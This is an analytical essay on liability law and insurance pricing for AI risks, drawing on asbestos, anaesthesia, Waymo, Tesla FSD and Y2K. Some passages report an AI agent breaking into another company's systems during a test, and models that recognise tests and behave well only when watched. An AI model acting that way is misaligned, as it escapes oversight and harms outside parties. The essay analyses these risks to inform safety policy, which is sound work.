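American law varies by state, but most states reach a similar result by limiting liability to foreseeable risks. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. The same limit applies to missing warnings. But a company cannot always rely on its own ignorance. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products.

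In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let asbestos companies argue that nobody could have known of the danger. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle*, it limited that ruling to the circumstances of the asbestos case and allowed the defence in a case about a drug. However, it required the manufacturer to prove that the information had been unavailable. This is a sensible compromise, since the manufacturer usually knows most about what it could have found out.

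The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) also places the burden of proof on the company, which is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the company itself knew is irrelevant, so the defence should fail if an ordinary test would have exposed the problem, even if the company never ran that test.

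The defence is probably narrower for software. Under the directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and the state of knowledge during that period also counts. An AI developer that could have updated a model in 2029 may therefore have trouble relying on what scientists knew in 2027. Showing that a defect arose after the sale also does not protect the developer if an update caused the defect or if the developer failed to supply an update needed for safety.

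### Evidence under the European rules

The directive also deals with part of Wagner's problem by making companies share what they know. Claimants still bear the burden of proof, but if they show that their claim is plausible, they can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court makes the same presumption if the product obviously malfunctioned or failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

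The family whose furniture was ruined by the rain could use these rules against the vendor of the AI agent, if they lived in the EU. The removal firm could not, because only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes.

Whether disclosure encourages safety research is less clear. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, the evidence that German courts can order a defendant to disclose may include test materials and monitoring data, so a company now takes a larger risk if it tests its product and ignores the results. But a company that never ran the test has no results to hand over. Courts can make a defendant compile existing information into a new document, which is much less than making it run an experiment. The presumption for complex cases helps more, because it can let a claimant win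 without the missing study.

German experts disagreed about the disclosure rules at a parliamentary hearing in April. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that a business association feared for companies' trade secrets, while a consumer group wanted a right to evidence before a lawsuit begins. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, saw little need for that right because he expected companies to disclose evidence early anyway when it would deter a hopeless claim. That may be true of reassuring evidence, but a company has much less reason to volunteer a damaging test result.

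The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A correction published in May fixed this date, although some guides, including Jones Day's, give it as after 9 December. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the 1985 rules will still apply to older products. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules, which matters for AI systems that developers change often.

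National governments have been slow to put the directive into law. In June, Jones Day found that only Hungary had adopted its legislation and that ten other countries had published drafts. Germany published its act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that the act also lets courts order evidence from third parties, such as suppliers and market regulators. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. It adds that countries may depart from the development-risks defence only under strict conditions.

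The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, a companion law for AI, in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Britain may follow the EU in treating software as a product. Its Law Commission is consulting on the idea until January 2027, and a final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

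### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers used widely for insulation and fireproofing. Its dust scars the lungs and causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs. These diseases often appear decades after exposure.

In their chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), David Gee and Morris Greenberg trace warnings about asbestos back to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, wrote in a bulletin of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to insure asbestos workers. Hoffman gave no figures, so it is unclear how many insurers refused them or when they started.

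Stronger evidence followed in 1930, when Edward Merewether and Charles Price reported to the British government that they had found lung scarring in 95 of the 363 asbestos workers they examined. Britain introduced dust regulations the next year. In 1955 Richard Doll reported that long-serving asbestos workers in one British factory had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1964 Irving Selikoff and colleagues found unusually high death rates among American workers who installed insulation.

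Yet American insurers kept selling general liability policies to asbestos companies, and asbestos exclusions did not become standard until the mid-1980s. The difference between life and liability insurance probably explains much of the delay. A life insurer pays when a customer dies, so it loses money on a dangerous occupation even if nobody can prove what caused the deaths, whereas a liability insurer pays only if someone wins a claim against its customer. Few people won such claims for decades, partly because workers' compensation laws prevented most employees from suing their employers.

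*Borel* opened the way for workers to sue asbestos manufacturers. Clarence Borel had installed insulation from 1936 to 1969. Thousands of lawsuits followed, and Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. RAND's *Asbestos Litigation* (2005) estimated that about 730,000 people had brought claims by the end of 2002, costing companies and their insurers $70 billion. In the late 2010s, the rating agency AM Best put American insurers' eventual asbestos losses at about $100 billion.

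Much of this money came from old policies. In *Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a federal appeals court ruled that insurers could be liable under every policy in force between a worker's first exposure and the time the disease appeared. An insurer might therefore owe money in 1985 under a policy from 1955.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that liability policies usually renew every year, which lets insurers charge more after a bad claims record. This works for a lorry fleet, because its crashes soon show up as claims. But an asbestos factory could fill its workrooms with dust throughout the 1950s and still have a good record. A higher premium in 1985 would have come too late to affect the company's behaviour or protect the workers who had already breathed in the dust.

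In principle, an insurer could have charged for the future claims. At 5 per cent interest, it would need about $1.8 million today to pay a $10 million claim in 35 years. But a rival that did not expect the claim could leave the $1.8 million out of its premium and win the customer.

Insurers can reduce their exposure to old conduct by covering only claims made during the policy year. This makes the price follow the latest evidence more closely. It also lets them stop offering cover as soon as a danger becomes known, possibly before most of the victims have fallen ill.

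Time limits on lawsuits create a similar gap. Claims under the new EU directive normally expire after ten years, or 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. Many people with mesothelioma fall ill more than 25 years after exposure, so such a limit would have prevented many asbestos victims from claiming under these rules.

### How AI risks become recognised

Asbestos is a poor guide to the many AI accidents that come to light within days, such as an agent cancelling the wrong booking, but a better one to harms that develop slowly or have several possible causes, such as damage to a chatbot user's mental health.

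A public incident can change what courts consider foreseeable. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, a developer whose agent attacks an outside company will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it. But even when a harm is recognised, insurers may not reward precautions against it, and some plan to exclude AI agents from coverage instead.

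Near misses could reveal dangers with less harm than disasters do. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The paper calls this its cheapest recommendation and the one its other proposals depend on, because insurers need to know how often losses happen and how large they are. But a company that reports its own near miss may give evidence to future claimants. The aviation system reduces this problem by removing names from reports and giving people who report honest mistakes some protection from penalties. Without similar protection, the companies with the most to report to an AI database would probably stay silent.

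Users also discover risks if they have a reason to check an AI system's work. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who asks an AI system whether a risky treatment is safe. The system is reliable with probability ρ, and otherwise its answer is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check whether the answer rests on sound information.

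Suppose the treatment is harmful in 20 per cent of cases. If ρ is 0.5, a favourable answer still leaves a 7.7 per cent chance of harm. Raising ρ to 0.8 reduces that chance to 2.7 per cent, so checking becomes less valuable. De Chiara and colleagues find that better technology can backfire by ending checks that were still worthwhile.

Making the expert liable encourages checking but gives the developer less reason to improve the system, and making the developer liable has the opposite effect. In the model, it is best to hold the expert liable only when human checking is essential, and the developer liable once the technology is accurate enough not to need it. This conclusion applies to errors that an expert can find by checking, and is less useful for dangers that nobody knows to look for.

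### Whether preventing accidents hides the danger

If incidents make people take a risk seriously, safety work that prevents incidents could reduce demand for more of it. The company with $6 billion in assets from the previous section refused a $20 million precaution because, with a 50 per cent chance of having to pay for the accident, it would have saved only $15 million a year. A smaller public incident might raise that chance to 70 per cent. The precaution would then save $21 million a year, enough to make it worthwhile. A charity that funds a tool to prevent the smaller incident may therefore leave the company unwilling to spend the $20 million.

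Governments may respond in the same way, regulating after an alarming accident and losing interest when nothing happens. Trout thinks availability bias, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind, affects the AI industry. If so, outside funding for safety may partly replace money that companies would have spent after the next scare. This funding could even do harm if early systems cause small, visible accidents and later ones can cause a disaster with no warning. Preventing the small accidents would then remove the last chance to learn from them.

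The argument is weaker for research into fundamentally safer designs, or into ways of verifying an international agreement, because such research would do little to hide today's problems. It is also weaker once a system could cause an irreversible disaster, because preventing an accident is then worth more than anything people could learn from it.

Companies may also draw the wrong lesson from early accidents. A company embarrassed by an agent's break-in might block the route the agent used without fixing the underlying problem. The system would be no safer, and the next accident would be less likely to serve as a warning. People inside the company who care about the larger danger could push for a better repair, which is a reason to keep doing safety work there.

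The history of asbestos is another reason not to rely on warnings. Inspectors, doctors and life insurers noticed the danger decades before American manufacturers had to pay much for it. An AI accident could also go unheeded if its victims cannot prove the cause or the company responsible can dismiss it as a freak event.

A company can also prevent an accident without concealing the danger. If a monitoring tool stops an AI agent from breaking into another company's systems, the agent's owner can publish the attempt, and insurers can learn from it without anyone being harmed. The owner may prefer to keep it secret, since publication could frighten customers and help claimants. The warning-signs argument is therefore strongest when companies keep the accidents they prevent secret, and it is a better argument for requiring them to report those accidents than for letting accidents happen.

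## Proving that a precaution works

Once others recognise a risk, a company still has to persuade its insurer that a precaution reduces it. A clean record is the easiest evidence to offer, but it proves very little when accidents are rare, because careless companies usually have clean records too.

The earlier precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A company's chance of going ten years without an accident is 90 per cent without the precaution and 95 per cent with it. An insurer that sees ten years without an accident therefore learns almost nothing about whether the company took the precaution.

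### How many quiet years count as proof

The rule of three gives the highest risk that a clean record leaves plausible. If an accident has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of no accident at all is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make the clean record less than 5 per cent likely, so the upper bound is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

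Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. A hundred years without an accident are therefore compatible with a risk as high as 3 per cent a year.

Drug researchers use the rule when a feared side effect does not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that methods also matter, because researchers who barely look for a side effect will not find one.

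To support the 0.5 per cent figure, companies that use the precaution would need 3/0.005, or 600, accident-free company-years. Twenty companies would take 30 years to accumulate them. But if the risk really is 0.5 per cent, 600 company-years will produce three accidents on average, and the chance of none is only 5 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of no accidents, the true risk would have to be about 0.04 per cent.

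Even 600 quiet years would show only that the risk is low. It might have been low before anyone bought the precaution. Showing that the precaution lowered it takes a comparison group, and the number of company-years needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the precaution. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With risks of 1 and 0.5 per cent, the study needs about 4,700 company-years in each group. The two groups together would have about 70 accidents, costing $700 billion.

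Both calculations assume that every company-year is an independent trial, that the risk is the same within each group, and that nobody hides or overlooks an accident. The comparison also assumes that the groups differ only in the precaution, which is rarely true unless the precaution is assigned at random, because careful companies tend to adopt precautions first. Independence is doubtful for AI. If 100 companies use the same model for six years, they supply 600 company-years of data, but one flaw could cause accidents at all of them, so the evidence may be closer to six years' worth.

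### How insurers weigh a client's own record

Actuaries, who calculate premiums, have a standard way of deciding how far to trust a short record. They mix the client's own claims rate with the average for similar clients:

estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class average

Z = n / (n + k)

In this formula, n is the number of claims an average client would have over the period, and k measures how much of the variation between clients is luck. k is 4 if the standard deviation of clients' true risks is half the average and claims otherwise arrive at random.

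When the insurer sets premiums from claims alone, Z is also the share of a real improvement that the premium reflects, on average. The table shows what a client gains by halving its risk, once it has five years of claims data at the lower risk.

| Expected claims in five years | Z | Average premium cut for halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.91 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.6% |

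A lorry fleet with 40 expected claims gets back most of the value of careful driving. The last row shows a $10 billion accident with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Halving that risk cuts the company's $100 million premium by about $600,000 a year, far less than the $20 million the precaution costs.

The robotaxi company Waymo has far more data than most users of AI, but its record still gets only partial weight. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes in four American cities over about 116 million miles. Z ranged from 0.12 in Austin to 0.46 in Phoenix. Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles, 48 per cent below the four-city average of 5.6, but its blended estimate is 4.4, only 22 per cent below the average.

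An insurer can avoid this problem by rewarding the precaution itself. It can offer a discount on the day a client installs a device, but only if someone has already collected evidence from thousands of other users that the device works.

### Anaesthesia

American anaesthetists found some evidence on whether precautions worked in their insurers' files. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up about 3 per cent of insured doctors but accounted for more than 10 per cent of malpractice payments. The American Society of Anesthesiologists persuaded insurers to let its members study the files of closed claims, which are disputes that have ended.

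*Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (Caplan et al., 1990) analysed 1,541 of these files. The largest group, 522 claims, involved breathing problems, and 85 per cent of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. Sometimes the anaesthetist had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. The reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented nearly three-quarters of the breathing injuries. They were thinking chiefly of the pulse oximeter, which clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath.

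Harvard's teaching hospitals began requiring continuous monitoring of breathing and circulation during anesthesia in 1985. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards the next year and later required pulse oximetry.

In 1989, John Eichhorn reported on about a million relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals. Anaesthesia caused ten serious accidents in 757,000 operations before the standards were introduced, and one in 244,000 afterwards. The rate fell by about 70 per cent, but if the standards had made no difference, there was about a one in five chance of a result this good. Because these accidents are so rare, a trial would need about 3.6 million patients in each group to detect a halving of the rate.

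Researchers also disagree about how much anaesthetic deaths fell nationally. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (1999) reported a fall from one death in 5,000 anaesthetics to about one in 200,000 or 300,000. In *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002), Robert Lagasse put the recent rate at about one in 13,000 and argued that changing definitions of an anaesthetic death had exaggerated the improvement.

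The insurance savings are clearer. In 2005 the Wall Street Journal reported that anaesthetists were paying less for malpractice cover, after inflation, than 20 years earlier. Safer care could explain the fall, although premiums also depend on the courts and on competition between insurers.

The monitors' share of the improvement is uncertain because training, drugs and equipment also improved in those years. Cheney and colleagues (2006), working with the same closed-claims project, found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had been falling since 1975, and the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of the two monitors. In a Danish trial, Møller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have pulse oximetry or not. The oximeters detected many more episodes of low oxygen, but deaths and complications did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial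 was far too small to rule out a benefit in the rare disasters that the monitors were meant to prevent.

The reviewers' verdicts are also weak evidence, because the reviewers knew how each case had ended. In a 1991 experiment, Caplan and colleagues gave anaesthetists case histories that were identical except for the outcome. The share who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary.

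The best evidence for the capnograph is probably how it works. A breathing tube placed in the gullet by mistake returns almost no carbon dioxide, so the device reveals the error within a few breaths, while there is still time to move the tube. The claims files had shown that this mistake killed people. Together, these facts make a good case for a device that costs less than a typical settlement, even though nobody has measured its effect on deaths.

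### Waymo's claims record

Driving is much easier to study. Crashes are common, companies can count miles, and insurers have an enormous record of human drivers for comparison.

In 2024 a team from Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin with a benchmark for human drivers. The benchmark used more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, adjusted for the postcodes where Waymo's cars drove. At that benchmark's rate, human drivers would have had about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, which were 88 and 92 per cent fewer.

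With so few claims, chance could have affected these results somewhat. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 78 to 95 per cent fewer property claims and from about 72 to 99 per cent fewer injury claims, so even the low ends are large improvements. Newer cars explain little of the difference. Jang notes that, compared with recent human-driven models with driver-assistance systems, the reductions were still 86 per cent for property claims and 90 per cent for injury claims.

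*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. The study's main weakness is that Waymo took part in it. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4 per cent higher.

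The Swiss Re study counts claims against Waymo, which are what a liability insurer pays, while the institute's study counts crashes regardless of fault. The institute's researchers also had to decide which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. They kept 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies, so their result depends partly on that judgment.

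In more recent figures, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo reported 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles to March. By September, Waymo (2026) had reached 270 million miles and estimated that its cars had prevented 841 crashes causing injury. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the results may not apply elsewhere, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

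Deaths alone are still too rare to show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND effectively applied the rule of three to driving. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was safer. Waymo has only just driven that far, and its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in 2025 in which a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo and several other stopped cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledged that 6.1 million miles were too few to draw conclusions even about severe injuries.

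### Lemonade's discount for Tesla drivers

The American insurer Lemonade already offers a discount for a less well-tested system. In January 2026, it began charging Tesla owners half its usual rate per mile when they use Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. The offer began in Arizona and reached Colorado in June (Recamara, 2026, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*).

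Lemonade bases the discount on Tesla's figures, which show 52 per cent fewer crashes overall with FSD. The reduction is 63 per cent away from highways but only 14 per cent on them. If those figures are right, an owner who uses FSD mainly on highways gets half off the mileage charge for a much smaller reduction in risk.

Tesla's safety claims for its self-driving software, FSD, may well be wrong. For *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's methods, and ten called the statistics misleading marketing. Tesla had compared its own crashes in which an airbag opened with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Crashes that require towing are much more common, so the comparison exaggerated FSD's safety about threefold. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which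 is much older and lacks recent safety features. According to Grieve, in *This Auto Insurer Is Offering a ‘50% Discount’*, outside analysts estimated that cars using FSD travel about three times as far between crashes as typical cars, not ten times as far, as Tesla had advertised. Even a corrected figure measures the software together with the person watching it, and drivers may switch it on mainly where driving is easy.

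The per-mile discount for using FSD lowers the total bill by a smaller percentage because it doesn't apply to the base premium. Grieve describes an Arizona customer who pays a base premium of $98.64 plus about 10 cents for an ordinary mile and 5 cents for an FSD mile. If the base premium covers a month in which the customer drives 1,000 miles, using FSD for all of them lowers the bill by about 25 per cent. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, calls the offer "marketing" and compares it to a shop that doubles the price of cereal before holding a half-price sale. Tesla's own insurance offers up to 10 per cent off to customers who use FSD for more than half their miles, according to Carrier Management (2026).

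Lemonade should soon find out whether it has set the right price. At the human rate of property damage claims in the Swiss Re study, about 15 million miles with FSD and another 15 million without it would be enough to detect a halving of the claim rate. About 1,300 cars can drive 15 million miles in a year, and Lemonade can see from Tesla's data which miles used FSD.

However, the insurer only needs to predict claims. If FSD miles are cheap to insure because owners use the system on easy roads, the discount could be profitable even if FSD prevents no crashes. A discount is therefore weak evidence that a precaution works, even when the insurer has its own money at stake.

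### The year 2000 bug

A precaution can also succeed without leaving proof that it worked. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could misread 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures.

A US Senate committee called the Y2K outcome a crisis averted. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending had been unnecessary, because countries and small organisations that did little also had few problems. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because the organisations that did little often relied less on computers, and they benefited when software companies fixed products that everyone used.

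The danger was real in at least some systems. In Sheffield, England, a hospital laboratory's software miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a Down's syndrome screening test.

Some companies asked their insurers to pay for the repairs. The telephone company GTE spent about $350 million and argued that its property policies covered the cost of preventing an insured loss. GTE could show exactly which defects it had fixed, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2004 because the policies excluded those defects.

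Engineers could test a single program for the year-2000 fault in advance. They ran a copy with the clock set to just before midnight on 31 December 1999, watched what happened, and repeated the test after the repair. This showed whether the repair worked, but not how much harm the fault would have done, since staff might have noticed it and done the work by hand.

### Counting an AI agent's mistakes

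The vendor of the removal firm's booking agent can run the same kind of test. It can give identical bookings to copies of the agent with and without a monitoring tool, and count the mistakes. It can also switch the tool on for a random half of its live bookings.

If the agent gets one booking in 500 wrong and the tool halves that rate, detecting the change takes about 23,500 bookings with the tool and as many without it. A removal firm with 20 bookings a day would need more than six years to collect both groups. A vendor serving 10,000 such firms could collect them in about six hours, but it should run the test for longer because the same mistake can occur many times on one busy Friday. A firm that wants a discount usually cannot produce this evidence itself, so it depends on the vendor to share it.

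The vendor also has to share the number of bookings that went well. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds that reported incidents with self-driving cars rose slightly over time, while incidents per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, but raw counts can mislead when use is growing. Mileage is often missing even for cars. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish the miles they drive.

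Updates make these records outdated. Jang points out that standard insurance methods assume a fairly stable risk, whereas each software release can change a self-driving car's risk abruptly. If a client would normally have eight claims a year, its record would get a weight of 0.91 after five years. If the vendor replaced the model every three months and the insurer ignored data from older versions, the record would never cover more than two expected claims, and the weight would never exceed 0.33. Many updates leave most behaviour unchanged, so ignoring all the old data is too strict, but the insurer needs evidence of which behaviour has stayed the same.

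New surroundings cause a similar problem. Jang used Waymo's record to forecast its crash rate in Miami. The 95 per cent range was 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold spread. The central estimate of 0.68 looks too low because it is less than a quarter of the rate in any of the four cities with data.

Rare disasters are much harder to rule out, even with simulated tasks that cost almost nothing. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without attacking another company's computers. By the rule of three, it might still attack in up to one task in 1,000. If it performs a million tasks a year, that could mean up to 1,000 attacks. Lowering the upper bound to one attack a year would take three million tests without an attack, all closely resembling real work.

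The agent may also behave differently in a test. In 2026 both AI developers and government testers reported that advanced models often suspect that someone is testing them. If the agent recognises 90 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves in real work. The upper bound then rises from one task in 1,000 to one in 100. Nobody knows which 300 to count, and if the agent recognises every test, the results put no upper bound on how often it misbehaves in real work.

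An agent may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, which is a reason to prefer precautions that work whatever the agent intends. A permission check stops an agent from cancelling a stranger's rental whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test, so an insurer can trust a test of the check more than a test of the agent's good behaviour. The vendor can also pay experts to look for ways around the check. They can show that particular workarounds fail, but they can't give the insurer a probability that the agent will find one that succeeds.

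## How insurers price a risk with few past losses

Insurers sell cover for risks that nobody has measured well, and the claims they expect to pay are only part of the price.

### The parts of a premium

The removal firm pays a premium of $6,000. Suppose the insurer expects to pay an average of $3,000 a year in claims for a firm like it. This average is the expected loss. Expenses such as brokers' commissions and claims handling take another $1,800, which leaves $1,200 for two less obvious costs.

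An insurer's price includes the cost of capital and a charge for ambiguity. The insurer needs spare money for years when claims are unusually high, and the investors who provide it want a return for the risk of losing it. Ambiguity is economists' word for not knowing the odds. A roll of a die is risky but not ambiguous, because each number has a known one in six chance, whereas nobody knows the chance that an AI agent will cancel a stranger's booking next year.

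Doherty and Kleindorfer (2003) point out that ambiguity is a problem for both the insurer and the customer. To stay solvent, the insurer needs to know how losses are distributed. The customer needs the same information to judge whether the price is reasonable.

Insurers track their pricing with the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. The removal firm's expected ratio is 50 per cent. Trout puts the usual target at 40 to 60 per cent. He treats a ratio above 90 per cent as a sign of underpricing or unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40 per cent as a sign of overpricing.

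### When losses share a cause

The cost of capital depends heavily on whether losses are correlated, meaning that a single cause hits many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $10 million loss. It expects ten losses a year, costing $100 million in total, whether or not they are correlated.

The insurer wants enough money to pay its claims in all but the worst year in 200, the standard European regulators use. It sets aside $100 million of its premiums for claims and raises the rest from investors, who charge 8 per cent a year.

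If the losses are independent, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. In a 1-in-200 year, 19 losses cost $190 million, so the insurer needs $90 million of capital. At 8 per cent, this capital costs $7.2 million a year, or $7,200 per client.

Now suppose all the clients use the same AI model, and the only danger is a flaw that would hit them all. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year the insurer owes $10 billion. The insurer needs $9.9 billion of capital, which costs $792,000 per client.

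| Link between the clients' losses | Cost of the 1-in-200 year | Capital charge per client | Premium before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $190 million | $7,200 | $107,200 |
| Ten groups of 100, each sharing one failure | $1 billion | $72,000 | $172,000 |
| All 1,000 share one failure | $10 billion | $792,000 | $892,000 |

The expected loss is $100,000 per client in every row, but the premium in the last row is more than eight times the premium in the first. In the middle row, the clients are split equally among ten unrelated models. Insurance would therefore be cheaper if businesses used a wider variety of models, even if none of the models became safer. An insurer can take advantage of this only if it knows which model each client uses.

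Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described the same problem to the Financial Times in November 2025. According to CSIS, he said insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

### What insurers charge for ambiguity

In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther explain that the standard economic model assumes an insurer cares only about its expected profit. Such an insurer would not charge extra for ambiguity about the probability of a loss. It would charge the same for a 1 per cent risk as for one equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 per cent.

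In practice, insurers charge more when the odds of a loss are unclear. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) surveyed actuaries, reinsurers and underwriters, the staff who decide which risks to accept and on what terms. All three groups wanted higher premiums for such risks. They seemed to start from the expected loss and adjust it for the danger of insolvency.

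Kunreuther, Hogarth and two colleagues measured the mark-up in a related survey published in 1995. They sent questionnaires to 896 underwriters at 190 insurance companies and received 171 replies. The underwriters priced cover for an earthquake, a leaking underground chemical tank or an unnamed danger. In one version of each case, experts agreed on the probability and size of the loss, while in others they disagreed about one or both. When experts disagreed about both, the average premium was 43 to 77 per cent higher than when they agreed on both. The underwriters were told to leave out expenses and profit, so neither explains the difference.

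The questions were hypothetical, and fewer than one in five underwriters replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The direction is more reliable because three professions gave the same kind of answer.

Some mark-up makes sense even for an insurer that isn't especially cautious. If the true risk is 1.5 per cent, it is that high for all 1,000 clients, so the extra losses don't average out across them. With independent losses and an equal chance that the risk is 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, the 1-in-200 year costs about $250 million, compared with $190 million if the risk is known to be 1 per cent. That adds $4,800 to a premium of $107,200, or less than 5 per cent.

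Doubt about whether losses are correlated matters far more. Suppose the insurer's experts see a 30 per cent chance that all its clients share a hidden flaw like the one described above. The chance of a $10 billion loss in any year is then 0.3 per cent. This is below one in 200, or 0.5 per cent, so the insurer needs only about $200 million to meet the standard. If the experts raise their estimate to 60 per cent, the yearly chance rises to 0.6 per cent and the insurer needs $10 billion. Revising an estimate that no one can yet verify could therefore multiply the premium several times.

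A cautious insurer might hold capital for the shared flaw before its experts change their minds. *Ambiguity and insurance* models an insurer that maximises profit while keeping its risk of ruin low, and that considers the whole range of estimates of that risk. Such an insurer will hold the capital even at 30 per cent if it gives enough weight to the highest estimate. This explains large mark-ups better than doubt about how often independent accidents happen. Insurers may also stop selling cover altogether. Hogarth and Kunreuther partly blame ambiguity for the collapse of private pollution cover and for the government's involvement in flood and nuclear insurance.

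### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurance industry's think tank, the Geneva Association, applies these criteria to generative AI.

| Criterion | What it requires | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
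| Randomness | Losses occur by chance and fairly predictably | Hard to judge without systematic testing |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the largest loss | **Fails:** one fault could disrupt many businesses |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | **Fails:** fines and false information can be very costly |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to measure | Little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
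| Information | The client knows little that the insurer doesn't | **Fails:** insurers struggle to check clients' systems |
| Premium | The price covers costs and is affordable | Uncertainty may make it too high for small firms |
| Limit | The cover is large enough to be useful | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content raises objections |
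| Law | The cover is legal and the rules are clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

The table marks the three failures that Jia and colleagues name. CSIS's summary of the report at one point lists loss frequency as a failure instead of average loss.

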